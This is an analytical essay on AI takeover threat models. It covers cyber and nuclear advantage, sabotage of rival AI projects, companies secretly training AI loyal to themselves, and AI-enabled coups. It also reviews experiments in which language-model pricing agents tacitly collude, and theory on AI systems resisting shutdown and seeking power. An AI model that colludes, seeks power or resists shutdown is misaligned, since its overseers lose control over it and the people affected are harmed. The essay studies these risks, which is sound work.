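When attacker and defender each find only a few flaws, they mostly find different ones, but when both search thoroughly, the defender finds nearly all of them and leaves little for the attacker. Garfinkel and Dafoe found the same pattern in a model of invasions. A wall along a whole border is worth much more than twice as much as a wall along half of it. Before the Second World War, for example, France fortified part of its eastern border but not its border with Belgium, and the German invasion plan exploited the gap.

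A lead in ability can give the attacker more usable flaws. If there are 10 flaws, and the attacker finds 8 and the defender finds 1, the attacker has 7.2 usable ones on average. But if the defender finds all 10, the attacker has none, however far ahead it is. A weaker defender can therefore be safe if it is good enough to find every flaw.

This is the most hopeful result for anyone facing a stronger AI, but it depends on both sides being able, in principle, to find every flaw. A much more capable AI might find some that the defender would never recognise. People also have to install repairs. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, note that the software behind power grids and water systems sometimes goes years or decades without repairs. For those systems, defence time could be far longer than attack time even if AI found every flaw immediately.

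Garfinkel and Dafoe judged the short-term effect of automating the search for flaws ambiguous. More searching helps attackers at first, but automated tools might all find the same flaws, which would help defenders.

In early November 2026, Richard Horne, head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), warned that there might soon be an unprecedented rise in cyber incidents. He also said that AI was helping people find and fix flaws "faster than ever" (Martin, 2026, *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Developers of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, had fixed more than a thousand vulnerabilities in one month.

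Three weeks later, the NCSC reported that AI-assisted attacks had risen markedly since September. According to Martin's *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (2026), AI had made attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, but they exploited no new weaknesses. The agency said good security practice would prevent nearly all the attacks it had seen, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026).

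This finding is about attackers who mostly used cheap open models or illegally resold access, so it is much weaker evidence about a project that has the best model in the world to itself. On December 1, the NCSC warned in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) that progress in the most advanced models "changes the risk calculus for all organisations". Two models had solved the hardest hacking test that Britain's AI Security Institute had built, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). The advice to organisations included installing software fixes within hours, which would shorten their defence time.

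But even a very successful cyberattack is usually not an attack in Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's sense, because the company can restore its data from backups, replace equipment and carry on. To remove a rival permanently, an attacker would have to prevent that recovery, which could take far longer than breaking in.

### Nuclear weapons and factories

A leader that won every contest between computers would still face states with nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore distinguish two levels of military advantage. A state with "subnuclear dominance" can subdue its adversaries in most ways, but they can still retaliate with nuclear weapons. A state with a "strategic monopoly" has also overturned the nuclear balance, leaving its rivals at its mercy. Only a strategic monopoly clearly amounts to a decisive strategic advantage over a nuclear power.

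Nuclear deterrence depends on a state being able to strike back after an attack. Introducing an interview with Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, Rodriguez explains that some theorists think advanced AI could take away that ability. But an attacker would need almost perfect success. Suppose a country has 300 warheads and an attacker has a 99% chance of disabling each one, independently of the others. On average three would survive, and the chance that none would is only about 5%. To have a 95% chance of disabling them all, the attacker would need a success rate of about 99.98% per warhead.

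The calculation would change if one weakness affected the whole arsenal, because all the warheads might fail together. An AI that is good at finding such shared weaknesses would be more dangerous than one that only made each strike more accurate. States worry about losing the ability to retaliate. In 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their missile defences, because a side that felt safe from retaliation might be tempted to strike first. In the 1980s, the United States spent heavily on a shield against nuclear missiles but failed to build one. This failure may be a poor guide to what a much more capable AI could design, but the AI would still have to get its design built and tested without alarming anyone.

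Deterrence has limits as well. It does little for countries that have neither nuclear weapons nor an ally willing to use them. It also prevents only actions that a state would risk nuclear war to stop, which probably don't include a company selling better products every year. A leader could become dominant without attacking anyone, by growing faster than everyone else.

Industrial growth takes factories, power stations and machines, which are much slower to copy than software. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) treats rapid industrial growth as a separate development from rapid technological growth. If a leader controlled 1% of the world's production and everyone else's production stayed the same, it would have to double its production between six and seven times to match the rest of the world combined. Governments would have almost seven years to tax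 it, regulate it or seize its factories if each doubling took a year, but less than seven months if each took a month. As long as the leader buys chips, fuel and machines from others, those suppliers can also refuse to sell.

### Sabotage by rivals

Rivals can act before the leader is ready to attack. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a state would sabotage any rival's AI project that seemed close to giving the rival complete dominance. The rival could lose control of its AI and endanger everyone, or keep control and dictate terms to everyone else. Either way, other powerful states would have a reason to stop the project early, and any state considering such a project would expect them to. Hendrycks and colleagues call this standoff mutual assured AI malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

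This adds an outsider who can strike during takeoff, which the Lag-Attack-Defence model lacks. The outsider succeeds if it can notice the danger, decide to act and disable the project in less than the leader's takeoff time plus its attack time. Suppose a government needs 90 days to do this and the leader's attack takes 6 days. If the takeoff lasts 180 days, the government has 96 days to spare. If it lasts 20 days, the leader can finish its attack on day 26, long before the government acts. Takeoff time no longer cancels out, and a slow takeoff makes it much harder for the leader to become unstoppable.

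Hendrycks and colleagues think this standoff already exists between the major powers, because a huge data centre is much easier to disrupt than to protect. They estimate that building one deep underground could take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one, and it would be vulnerable during construction. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* describes their argument as a forecast of what great powers will fear and how they will respond. The forecast could be right even if the standoff is undesirable.

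The historical precedents are mixed. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. But it didn't, and China tested its first bomb in 1964. The Stuxnet computer worm damaged Iran's nuclear enrichment plant, but it set the programme back without ending it. A state that feared for its survival might act more decisively, but only if it recognised the danger in time. That could be hard because an AI that improves rapidly inside an existing data centre may look much like an ordinary commercial service.

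Sabotage could also start a war. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) supports restraint but warns that if AI projects became very hard to sabotage, the only remaining threat would be a missile attack, a situation it calls "dangerously unstable". Hendrycks and colleagues themselves say that the standoff has to be maintained. They recommend that states agree in advance which responses to expect, keep large data centres away from cities, and allow inspections that can distinguish a dangerous project from an everyday service.

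Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein thought that AIs would attack less if they knew less about their rivals' abilities, while Hendrycks and colleagues want states to know more. The difference comes mostly from whether the rivals can bargain. States that can make and check agreements can use information to avoid a needless fight, but in Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's model nobody can make a deal, so a leader that learns it is ahead has more reason to attack. Which advice is better depends on whether the powers involved can trust or enforce a bargain.

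### A company and its own government

Foreign sabotage may not restrain a company that has overtaken its own government. *Could a company overpower nations?* (Cotra, 2026) argues that governments will increasingly need AI to defend themselves against other people's AI, much as police need cars to catch criminals who drive. If a fast takeoff widened the leading company's advantage enough, other systems might not be able to protect anyone against its AI. In Cotra's example, we might then have to rely "entirely on Claude to protect ourselves from Claude".

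The company could sell its AI to the army and the police but secretly train it to obey the company, so that the government depended on systems it didn't control. Or it could keep its best AI to itself and use it to develop advanced weapons. Cotra thought it plausible that these could threaten even the US military, but only if the takeoff was fast. The company would also have to produce and test the weapons without the government stepping in, which would be hard with its data centres on that government's territory.

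Cotra saw two possible remedies. One is to make companies sell any model they use internally. In the Lag-Attack-Defence model, this would cut the lag to almost nothing, and the first AI would win only if attacks were quicker than defences, but criminals and hostile states might get the model too. The other remedy is to make companies train their AI to obey the law instead of the company, with internal controls so that nobody can secretly change its loyalties. Both would need an outside body to check that companies complied. Cotra was less keen on keeping several companies level, because a closer race leaves each of them less time for safety.

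A reader named Linch commented that governments would more likely take partial or full control of AI companies. This would prevent a company from overpowering the state, but it would give the AI to whoever runs the state, which is also dangerous.

*Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026), published in Forethought's newsletter, puts the chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future at about 23%. Most of that risk involves a head of government. The two most likely routes are an autocracy overtaking the democracies in AI and a democratic leader teaming up with a leading AI company. Routes that involve only the head of an AI company add up to about 8%. That figure is low mainly because the company's government could see the danger and has the means to stop it.

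These figures come partly from gut estimates and partly from a simple model whose inputs are other gut estimates, and nonplus gives wide ranges for them. They assume that superintelligence arrives this century and that AI reliably does what the people controlling it intend. If there were a 50% chance that both assumptions hold, this route would add about 11.5 percentage points to the overall risk that so few people take control. The 23% excludes the risk that AI takes control for itself, because it assumes that the AI is obedient.

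Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue in *AI-enabled coups* (2025) that the two dangers could still unfold in much the same way. They suggest that anyone who wanted to take over the world might do best to start with a coup in the country that leads in AI, probably the United States. A successful coup would give them a nuclear arsenal, a vast economy and the legal power to shut down competing AI companies, without having to defeat the country from outside.

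## When do many AI systems amount to one agent?

The arguments about leads, attacks and coups treat each AI as a separate contestant, but the number of systems doesn't determine the number of agents. If a leader's five rivals all follow one plan, the leader has only one opponent. Copies of a single program, on the other hand, may work for opposing sides.

### Superhuman ability from bounded services

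Writers have usually pictured superintelligence as a rational agent with a utility function. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) proposed a different model, Comprehensive AI Services. Sotala (2020) defined a service as something that delivers bounded results for some task, using bounded resources in bounded time. A superhuman translator would be one example. It might need to understand engineering, history and science, but its task would end once it had translated the document.

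Drexler's *The Comprehensive AI Services framework* (2019), a set of workshop slides, argues that AI systems come from research and development, a collection of tasks that AI services can automate. Automation improves the research, which produces better services, including better research services. Eventually people could order a new service for almost any job. General intelligence would then lie in the ability to keep producing services, and an intelligence explosion could happen without any single system that pursues its own goals.

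The main objection is commercial. Someone who needs a contract translated can buy a translation, but someone who wants to get richer might prefer to give an AI some money and tell it to make more, without choosing and supervising every step. Drexler's model leaves room for such agents. *Comprehensive AI Services* quotes him calling them "a class of service-providing products", and he denied only that progress depends on them. The objection therefore gives a reason to doubt that people would stop at bounded services, though it doesn't show that those services would be less capable.

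Bounded services can also add up to something much more like a persistent agent when a short text file carries notes from one to the next. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, had language models set prices for simulated firms over 300 rounds. Each price came from a separate call to the model, with no memory of earlier calls, so each call fits Sotala's definition of a service. But the model ended every call by writing plans and insights for the next one, and the chain of calls pursued long-run profit. In a test with only one seller, all 12 runs settled close to the most profitable price, but only 6 of 12 did when the researchers erased the notes between rounds.

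### Patchwork AGI

Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) have applied a similar idea to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any task people routinely do. *Distributional AGI Safety* suggests that AGI may first appear as a "patchwork", a network of agents that have general ability only when they work together. In its example, agent A has to produce a financial report. It asks B to find news and company filings, C to extract the figures, and D to write and run code that analyses the trends. A then combines the results into a report that none of the four could have produced alone.

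Tomašev and colleagues expect such networks mainly because the best general model is too expensive for most tasks, so businesses use cheaper specialists. Common communication standards also help agents find and use one another's skills. A network could become general gradually, or suddenly if someone introduced a better program for dividing up the work. People might not notice at first, because they normally test one model at a time. Tomašev and colleagues therefore recommend tracking the hardest tasks that groups of agents can do, and looking for stable clusters of agents that exchange a lot of information.

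Such monitoring would detect a new ability, but not necessarily a new agent. The world economy can make a smartphone, which no single person could do, but nobody directs the whole economy towards making one. In the financial report example, A directs the others, so the four agents resemble a small firm. If a thousand customers hired B, C and D for unrelated jobs, those three agents would be part of a market.

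### Group agents

A network could also become an agent in its own right. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a fully automated corporation. It draws on *Group Agency* (2011), in which the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit set out three conditions for agency. An agent has representational states, which depict how things are, motivational states, which specify how things should be, and the capacity to act on both by intervening when the world doesn't match its aims. A company can meet these conditions if it has targets, an agreed view of its market, and procedures for making decisions based on both. A market doesn't meet them because it has no targets, although its prices reflect a great deal of information.

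List and Pettit also argued that a group's views can differ from its members' views. Suppose three AIs run a company that launches a product only if it is both safe and profitable.

| | Safe? | Profitable? | Launch? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First AI | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second AI | Yes | No | No |
| Third AI | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Suppose three AIs run a company. Most of them think a product is safe and most think it is profitable, but most oppose launching it. To act consistently, the company needs a rule for such cases. If it votes on safety and profit separately and bases its decision on the results, it will launch a product that two of the three AIs oppose. Someone who tested each AI separately and found two of them cautious would have predicted the company's decision wrongly.

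Large groups of AIs may be easier to direct centrally than large groups of people. A human chief executive can talk to only a few people a day and needs layers of managers to reach the rest. Genewein and colleagues note that an AI chief executive might be able to talk to every worker directly. They leave open whether central direction or markets would prevail, and expect the answer to depend on the situation.

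### Copies and shared training

Copies of one model are the extreme case of a closely coordinated group. Tomašev and colleagues expect less conflict of aims among copies, but that depends on what each copy's goal is. If every copy aims to maximise the number of paperclips in the world, they share one goal, and it doesn't matter to that goal which of them survives. But if each aims to maximise the output of its own factory, a thousand identical copies have a thousand competing goals. Instructions can also give copies conflicting goals, as with the copies that work for rival banks.

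Copies also tend to make the same mistakes. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, measured how much independent evidence a team provides. They started from a formula in survey statistics. If the answers of N agents have a correlation of ρ with one another, the agents are worth this many independent ones:

N ÷ (1 + (N − 1) × ρ)

With no correlation, 30 agents count as 30 independent agents. With a correlation of 0.5, they count as 30 ÷ 15.5, or about 1.9, and adding more agents cannot raise the figure above 2.

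In Bertalanič and Fortuna's main experiments, up to 30 copies of a small open-weight model answered questions separately, then revised their answers twice after seeing what the others had written. Judged by the variety of their final answers, 30 copies were equivalent to about 1.2 independent agents on hard multiple-choice questions and about 1.8 on hard arithmetic problems. When the copies reconsidered the arithmetic problems without seeing one another's answers, the figure was about 6, so discussion had made their answers much more alike. Of the changes the researchers tried, only mixing models from different families raised the limit on how many independent agents a group could be equivalent to.

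Agreement on the same wrong answer is stronger evidence of a common origin than agreement on the right one, since agents that all know the right answer will agree anyway. Singer and Garzino Demo (2026) point out in *The Future of AI is Many, Not One* that a model criticising its own work has the same gaps in knowledge that caused its errors. They make a similar point about "mixture of experts" models, which send each piece of text to a few specialised parts. Developers train these parts together towards a single objective, so they share blind spots and don't count as a diverse team.

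Similar errors don't imply similar aims. Two calculators with the same faulty chip make identical mistakes but have no common goal. But if training accidentally gave a model a goal about the world at large, every copy would have that goal, and the copies might work towards it in the same way without ever exchanging a message. To a lesser extent, models from different companies could also share such a goal if their developers used similar data and methods.

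### Collusion without an agreement

AIs can also act together when their owners are competitors. In tacit collusion, firms keep prices high without agreeing to do so. Fish and colleagues tested for this with two sellers, each using GPT-4 to set its prices. After every round, each model received both prices and its own firm's sales and profit. The models could not communicate, and their instructions were to maximise long-run profit, with no suggestion that they cooperate. Each unit cost 1 to make. The competitive price, at which neither seller could gain in a single round by changing its price, was 1.47, while a monopolist that owned both firms would have charged 1.92.

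Under the experiment's demand formula, a seller that cuts its price earns more at first but loses out if the other seller retaliates. If both charge 1.92, each earns about 33.8 per round. If one cuts its price to 1.66, it earns about 41.0 in that round and the other earns only 20.2. But if the other then charges the competitive price from that point on, neither can do better than to charge that price too, and each earns 22.3. The seller that cut its price therefore gains about 7 once and loses more than 11 in every later round. A seller that gives enough weight to future profits and expects retaliation will keep its price high.

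Fish and colleagues ran the experiment 21 times with each of two sets of instructions, and both led to prices above the competitive level. When the instructions stressed long-run profit, the sellers together earned almost as much as a monopolist would have. When the instructions mentioned that lower prices sell more, the average price was lower, at 1.69. Only 239 of about 88,000 sentences in the models' notes mentioned price wars, but nearly all of those were warnings against them. When the researchers reset runs to an earlier round and added such a warning to the notes, the models set higher prices, which is good evidence that these warnings can keep prices up. In February 2026 they repeated the experiment with the much newer GPT-5.2, and the average price was 1.79, about 70% of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price.

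This cooperation is easy to disrupt in some ways but not in others. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) varied the sellers in a similar market, mostly using the open-weight model DeepSeek-R1. Their "patient" sellers had instructions to maximise profit over a long period.

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient sellers | 22% |
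| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
| One with more price data than the other | 7% |
| One patient, one using a simple trial-and-error program | 2% to 8% |
| One using a larger model, one a smaller model | 21% |
| Three patient sellers | 36% |
| Four patient sellers | 11% |
| Five patient sellers | 3% |

Differences in patience and information weakened the collusion, but a difference in model size had almost no effect on the final price. The larger model set a high price and the smaller one followed. So a gap in ability between two AIs doesn't guarantee that they will compete, and may even help them coordinate by making it clear which one leads.

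How a firm uses a model also matters. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) studied a harsher market in which the cheaper seller wins every customer. Models that chose a price each round after seeing the full record of past prices kept prices high when they faced sellers of the same kind. Other models saw only a summary of past results and, every 25 rounds, set the odds of charging each possible price. When two of these competed, prices fell towards the competitive level.

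AIs can coordinate on more than price. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), firms chose how much of several goods to produce, and their agents divided the markets between them. But all these experiments took place in small simulated markets, and the cooperation was narrow, since two sellers can act like a monopolist towards their customers while each still wants to take the other's business.

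### Bargains that merge goals

AIs that want different things might agree to adopt a shared goal. Suppose one AI wants paperclips and another wants staples, and together they control two factories. The north factory can make 80 tonnes of paperclips or 40 tonnes of staples, and the south factory can make 40 tonnes of paperclips or 80 tonnes of staples.

- If they divide each factory's time equally, they get 60 tonnes of paperclips and 60 of staples.
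- If they fight for both factories with an even chance of winning, each can expect 0.5 × 120 = 60 tonnes of its product, minus whatever the fight destroys.
- If they build a joint successor that maximises the total tonnage of paperclips and staples, it uses each factory for what it makes best and produces 80 tonnes of each.

Both AIs do better by merging, and everyone else then faces a single maximiser. If one AI were stronger, it could insist that the successor give its product more weight. As long as both products have some weight, no other plan could be better for both AIs than the one the successor chooses. A plan that was better for both would have a higher weighted total, so the successor would have chosen it.

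Good's suggestion that American and Russian oracles would merge into one was an early version of this idea. The main difficulty is enforcing such an agreement. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein doubted that a leader would keep a bargain if it could still gain by attacking after its rival had made concessions. A merger would solve this only if each AI could check the successor's goal before handing over its resources, and neither could hold anything back.

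The nearest practical proposals are much more modest. Tomašev and colleagues recommend smart contracts, which are programs that release a payment automatically once an agent has met the agreed terms, and deposits that agents forfeit if they misbehave. These could enforce a deal over a financial report, but an ordinary program can't judge whether a complicated report is good, so the contract would need an AI judge that both sides trust. A promise to give up a goal permanently would be far harder to enforce, and the case for mergers based on such promises is so far theoretical.

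### Do diverse teams work better?

Singer and Garzino Demo argue that major discoveries are more likely to come from teams of different AIs than from one superintelligent model. They give three reasons. A diverse team explores more possible solutions, because one member can make progress where another's method gets stuck. Such a team is also slower to settle on a mistaken idea. For decades most researchers blamed stomach acid for ulcers, partly because an influential study seemed to rule out bacteria, but a few kept looking and eventually showed that bacteria were the cause. Finally, a team can include both cautious and bold members, while a single researcher finds it hard to be both.

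Some experiments support them. In *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (2026), mixing three small open-weight models worked better than using the same computing power to add copies of one model. In *AgentFugue* (2026), agents pooled their reasoning through a shared hub, and results improved as the team grew, faster when it contained different models.

Other controlled comparisons are much less favourable to teams. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tested 260 combinations of models, tasks and team designs, giving single agents and teams the same tools and amount of computation. Team performance ranged from 80.8% better than a single agent's, on financial analysis that was easy to divide into parts, to 70% worse, on planning in which each step depended on the last. Teams tended to do worse once a single agent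 could solve more than about 45% of the tasks. If that pattern holds, better models will benefit less from working in teams, though the statistical model behind it explained only about 37% of the variation in performance.

*Do More Agents Help?* (Fu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared six designs for teams of agents with a single agent on ten sets of problems, using GPT-4.1 throughout. One design beat the single agent, by 79.7% to 76.7%, and the other five trailed it by 1.7 to 8.8 percentage points. On a separate test of research and file handling, the design that had beaten the single agent did slightly worse than it, and one of the other five did best.

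Teams often fail to make good use of what their members know. In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, Pappu, El and colleagues (2026) had teams of four different models discuss a question for four rounds and then vote. The teams scored 6.3% to 41.1% below their best member, even when they were told which member had the most expertise. Members tended to compromise between expert and inexpert opinions, though this also meant that a member told to sabotage the team did little damage. Fu and colleagues found a similar weakness on 371 school mathematics problems, where one team changed 36 correct first answers to wrong ones and corrected only 6 wrong ones.

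*When Agents Disagree* (2026) offers an explanation that fits both sets of results. Diversity gives a team a wider range of candidate answers, which helps only if the step that chooses the final answer is good enough. Singer and Garzino Demo were also writing about scientific breakthroughs, while most of these experiments used short tasks with known answers and models that are no longer among the best. The evidence therefore counts against the idea that teams are generally better, but it hardly tests their claim about scientific discovery.

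A diverse team is still a single agent to outsiders if its members use different methods but work towards one objective and produce one decision. Singer and Garzino Demo also describe looser "ecosystems", in which separate groups of AIs have competing aims and check one another's findings. Only this kind of diversity keeps decisions divided among several groups.

### Three questions to ask

Three questions help to decide whether a set of AI systems amounts to one agent.

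**Do they share a goal?** To count as one agent, the systems must pursue the same outcome. Having the same training or making the same mistakes is not enough.

**Can they make binding agreements?** If they can, even systems with opposed goals may follow a common plan.

A group of AI systems is more like one agent if a manager can stop every worker and no worker can stop the manager. If several systems can each block the others, power is still divided, even if they usually cooperate.

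| Case | Shared goal? | Binding agreements? | Can one part stop another? | How many agents? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies that carry out one company's plan | Yes | Not needed | The company can stop any copy | One |
| Copies that work for rival banks | No | Only through the banks' contracts | Each bank can stop its own copies | Several |
| Two sellers that keep prices high | No | No | Either can end the collusion by cutting its price | One on price, otherwise two |
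| Paperclip and staple AIs after a merger | Yes | Yes | No, if neither kept any power back | One |
| Market of bounded services | No | For particular jobs | Buyers can drop any service | Many |

Whether many systems act as one agent is easiest to see when their interests conflict. In experiments by Keppo and colleagues, making one of the two sellers short-sighted cut the price increase by more than half, which showed how fragile their coordination was. Researchers could similarly test a group of copies by giving one copy a chance to do better at its own task at the expense of the common plan. If the copy declines, or the others stop it, the group is acting as one agent.

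## Do more capable AIs behave like maximisers of one fixed goal?

A group of AIs could act as one agent without being an optimiser. It might pursue different goals at different times, or have no goal beyond its current task. But many writers have expected capable AIs to become maximisers with one fixed goal, because agents with inconsistent preferences can end up worse off by their own standards.

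### Money pumps

Suppose a machine prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay 1 unit to swap what it has for something it prefers. It starts with A. A trader offers it C in exchange for A and 1 unit, and it accepts. The trader then sells it B for C and 1 unit, and finally A for B and 1 unit. The machine has A again but is 3 units poorer, and after a hundred rounds it will have lost 300 units.

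This "money pump" doesn't work on a machine that ranks A above B, B above C, and A above C. The trader can sell it two upgrades, from C to B and from B to A, but then has nothing left to sell. A machine that often deals with clever traders would do better without cycles in its preferences. But a machine with cyclic preferences could also protect itself by remembering what it started with and refusing to pay to get it back.

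### The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem

In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved a theorem about choices between lotteries, meaning options whose outcomes have known probabilities. They assumed four things about an agent's preferences:

- **Completeness:** given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or is exactly indifferent.
- **Transitivity:** if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C.
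- **Continuity:** if it prefers A to B and B to C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good to it as B.
- **Independence:** if it prefers A to B, it still prefers A when both are part of a larger lottery that is otherwise the same.

They proved that such an agent has a utility function, which gives every outcome a numerical score, and that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility.

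The proof shows how to find the numbers. We give the best outcome a utility of 1 and the worst a utility of 0. For any other outcome, we find the gamble between the best and worst that the agent considers exactly as good. If that gamble has a 60% chance of the best outcome, the utility is 0.6. Continuity guarantees that such a gamble exists, and independence lets us substitute it for the outcome in any lottery. An even chance of outcomes worth 0.6 and 0.2 is then equivalent to a 40% chance of the best outcome, and its expected utility is also 0.4. Every lottery reduces to a chance of the best outcome in this way, and the agent prefers the lottery with the higher chance.

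The theorem is not evidence that real agents meet the four conditions, and people often don't. In an example from the economist Maurice Allais, many people prefer $1 million for certain to a lottery with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Many of the same people prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. If getting nothing has a utility of 0, the first choice implies that 0.11 × u($1m) is greater than 0.10 × u($5m), and the second implies the opposite.

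The theorem also applies only to preferences at a single moment. An agent could satisfy all four conditions every day and have a different utility function each day, so the theorem doesn't show that an agent would keep one fixed goal.

### Basic drives and the search for power

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that AIs with almost any goal would tend to improve themselves, make their preferences consistent, protect their goals from change, prevent tampering with how they measure success, defend themselves, and acquire resources. A chess-playing robot, for example, would resist being switched off because it can't win games while off. Inconsistent preferences would waste an AI's resources, and an AI able to modify itself would notice the waste and correct it.

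Omohundro described these drives as tendencies that would be present unless something counteracted them. Their strength depends on the goal and the circumstances. A robot that only has to finish one game by noon gains little from a second power station. Even a robot with a much larger goal might not try to take the power station if it expected to fail and lose everything.

Alexander Turner and colleagues turned part of this argument into mathematics in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). In a simple case, a machine can either let someone switch it off, which leads to one final outcome, or stay on and choose among three others. If goals score the four outcomes at random, with no ties, shutdown scores highest a quarter of the time, so staying on is the best choice for three-quarters of possible goals. If staying on led to 99 outcomes, it would be the best choice for 99% of goals.

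The general proof also relies on symmetry. For every goal that ranks shutdown first, we can swap shutdown's score with that of each of the three other outcomes in turn, which gives three goals for which staying on is best. Turner and colleagues proved similar results for a large class of environments in which one choice keeps more options open than another.

The main limit of the 2021 theorems is that they describe proportions of possible goals, and developers don't pick goals at random. Developers who train a machine to accept shutdown are deliberately aiming for a goal in the minority that favours accepting it. The theorems also cover only machines that act optimally in an environment they fully understand, though in 2022 Turner and Prasad Tadepalli extended them to many other ways of making decisions, including some that fall well short of maximising. Turner has since warned against using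 the theorems to predict what trained systems will do. They are better evidence that a carelessly chosen goal would be dangerous than that training will produce such a goal.

### Can a utility function explain too much?

In 2018 the AI researcher Rohin Shah objected that any behaviour maximises some utility function. For example, a robot that only twitches perfectly maximises a function that assigns 1 to the history of the world in which it twitches exactly as it does, and 0 to every other history. Yet nobody would expect this robot to seek power. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* accepts that coherence, meaning consistent preferences, rules out no behaviour and doesn't logically require an agent to be goal-directed.

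One reply is to restrict what the utility function can be about. Suppose a robot's utility depends only on the room where it ends up. It can reach the kitchen or the garage from either the hall or the stairs. From the hall it goes to the kitchen, but from the stairs it goes to the garage. No ranking of the rooms makes both choices strictly best, so the robot's behaviour can now refute the claim that it is maximising. *Coherence of Caches and Agents* (johnswentworth, 2024) also uses a simple environment to show that coherence can have real consequences. But this reply adds an assumption about what the machine's goals concern, which the theorem doesn't supply.

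Another test of whether a system has a goal is whether its utility function is simpler than the behaviour it explains. The twitching robot fails this test because its function is just a record of its twitches. The chess program passes because "win the game" is a very short description that helps to predict good moves in millions of positions nobody has seen before. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* similarly accepts that Shah's argument is technically sound but argues that it misses an important connection between coherence and goals.

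Grace (2021) defended a weaker claim in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*. If a machine already pursues certain outcomes to some extent, and its inconsistencies prevent it from achieving some of them, there is pressure to remove those inconsistencies. The pressure could come from the machine itself or from developers who want a better product.

This is plausible, but how strong the pressure is depends on how often the inconsistencies matter. A cycle that costs a machine one cent a year doesn't need to be repaired. The pressure also doesn't determine the final goal, because the machine with a cycle could escape the money pump by ranking A, B or C first.

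### Preferences with gaps

AI safety writers had often cited theorems as proof that any agent who can't be represented as maximising expected utility will sometimes follow a plan that is worse than another available plan. In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley argued that no such theorem exists. The hardest condition to justify is completeness, which requires that, for any two options, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them.

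Suppose a machine prefers 100 tonnes of paperclips to 99 tonnes, but has no preference between either amount and 100 tonnes of staples. Its preferences have a gap, which is different from indifference. If it were indifferent between the staples and 100 tonnes of paperclips, it would prefer the staples to 99 tonnes of paperclips.

The machine can keep this gap in its preferences between paperclips and staples without being exploited, if it never chooses anything worse than an option it has already turned down. Without this rule, it might swap 100 tonnes of paperclips for the staples, then swap the staples for 99 tonnes of paperclips. It has no preference against either swap, but it would lose a tonne. With the rule, it refuses the second swap because it has already given up 100 tonnes.

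A commenter on *There are no coherence theorems* replied that Thornley needed a stronger case against completeness and against other possible ways of exploiting such an agent. The commenter also called the title wrong because the mathematical theorems do exist. This second objection is largely about what counts as a "coherence theorem".

A more substantial reply, which John Wentworth and David Lorell developed in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), is that a machine with gaps may miss out on gains. Suppose it refuses any trade that costs it either paperclips or staples. Tomorrow it will get one of two offers, with equal probability:

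- gain 10 tonnes of paperclips and lose 1 tonne of staples
- gain 10 tonnes of staples and lose 1 tonne of paperclips

If the machine refuses both offers, it gains nothing. If it commits today to accepting whichever offer comes, it can expect 4.5 more tonnes of each product (0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 1), so it has a reason to commit. But once it has committed, it acts as if it had a rate of exchange between the two products.

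This shows that opportunities to trade can fill gaps in preferences, much as two AIs with different goals might gain by merging. But not every gap would necessarily disappear, because the machine has to foresee the trades and be able to commit itself, and some gaps may never leave it worse off. Designers might also want to keep certain gaps, for instance so that a machine has no preference about when people switch it off.

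### Do models give consistent answers?

Whether training produces maximisers is an empirical question, and it is easy to mistake competence for a fixed goal. An accountant who works for a bank in the morning and a charity in the afternoon may be very consistent in both jobs, but we can't infer a single goal that explains everything the accountant does. Likewise, a language model that spends hours fixing a program may have no goal beyond fixing it.

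In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) ran the most direct test of whether models have consistent preferences. They gave 23 language models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and asked which they preferred. The models could answer only "A" or "B". Because models sometimes favour whichever option comes first, the researchers asked each question in both orders, so a model that always answered "A" would look indifferent.

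They then looked for cycles. A model answering at random would produce a cycle in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes, since 2 of the 8 possible combinations of answers are cycles. The largest models did so in less than 1%. As models became more capable, a single utility function also predicted their choices better, and their ratings of lotteries came closer to the expected utility of the possible outcomes.

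In another test, the models answered open questions, such as which painting they would save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with the highest estimated utility more than 60% of the time, which is evidence that the forced choices reflect more than the format of the questions. But they named something else in up to 40% of their answers, which is a lot for a maximiser.

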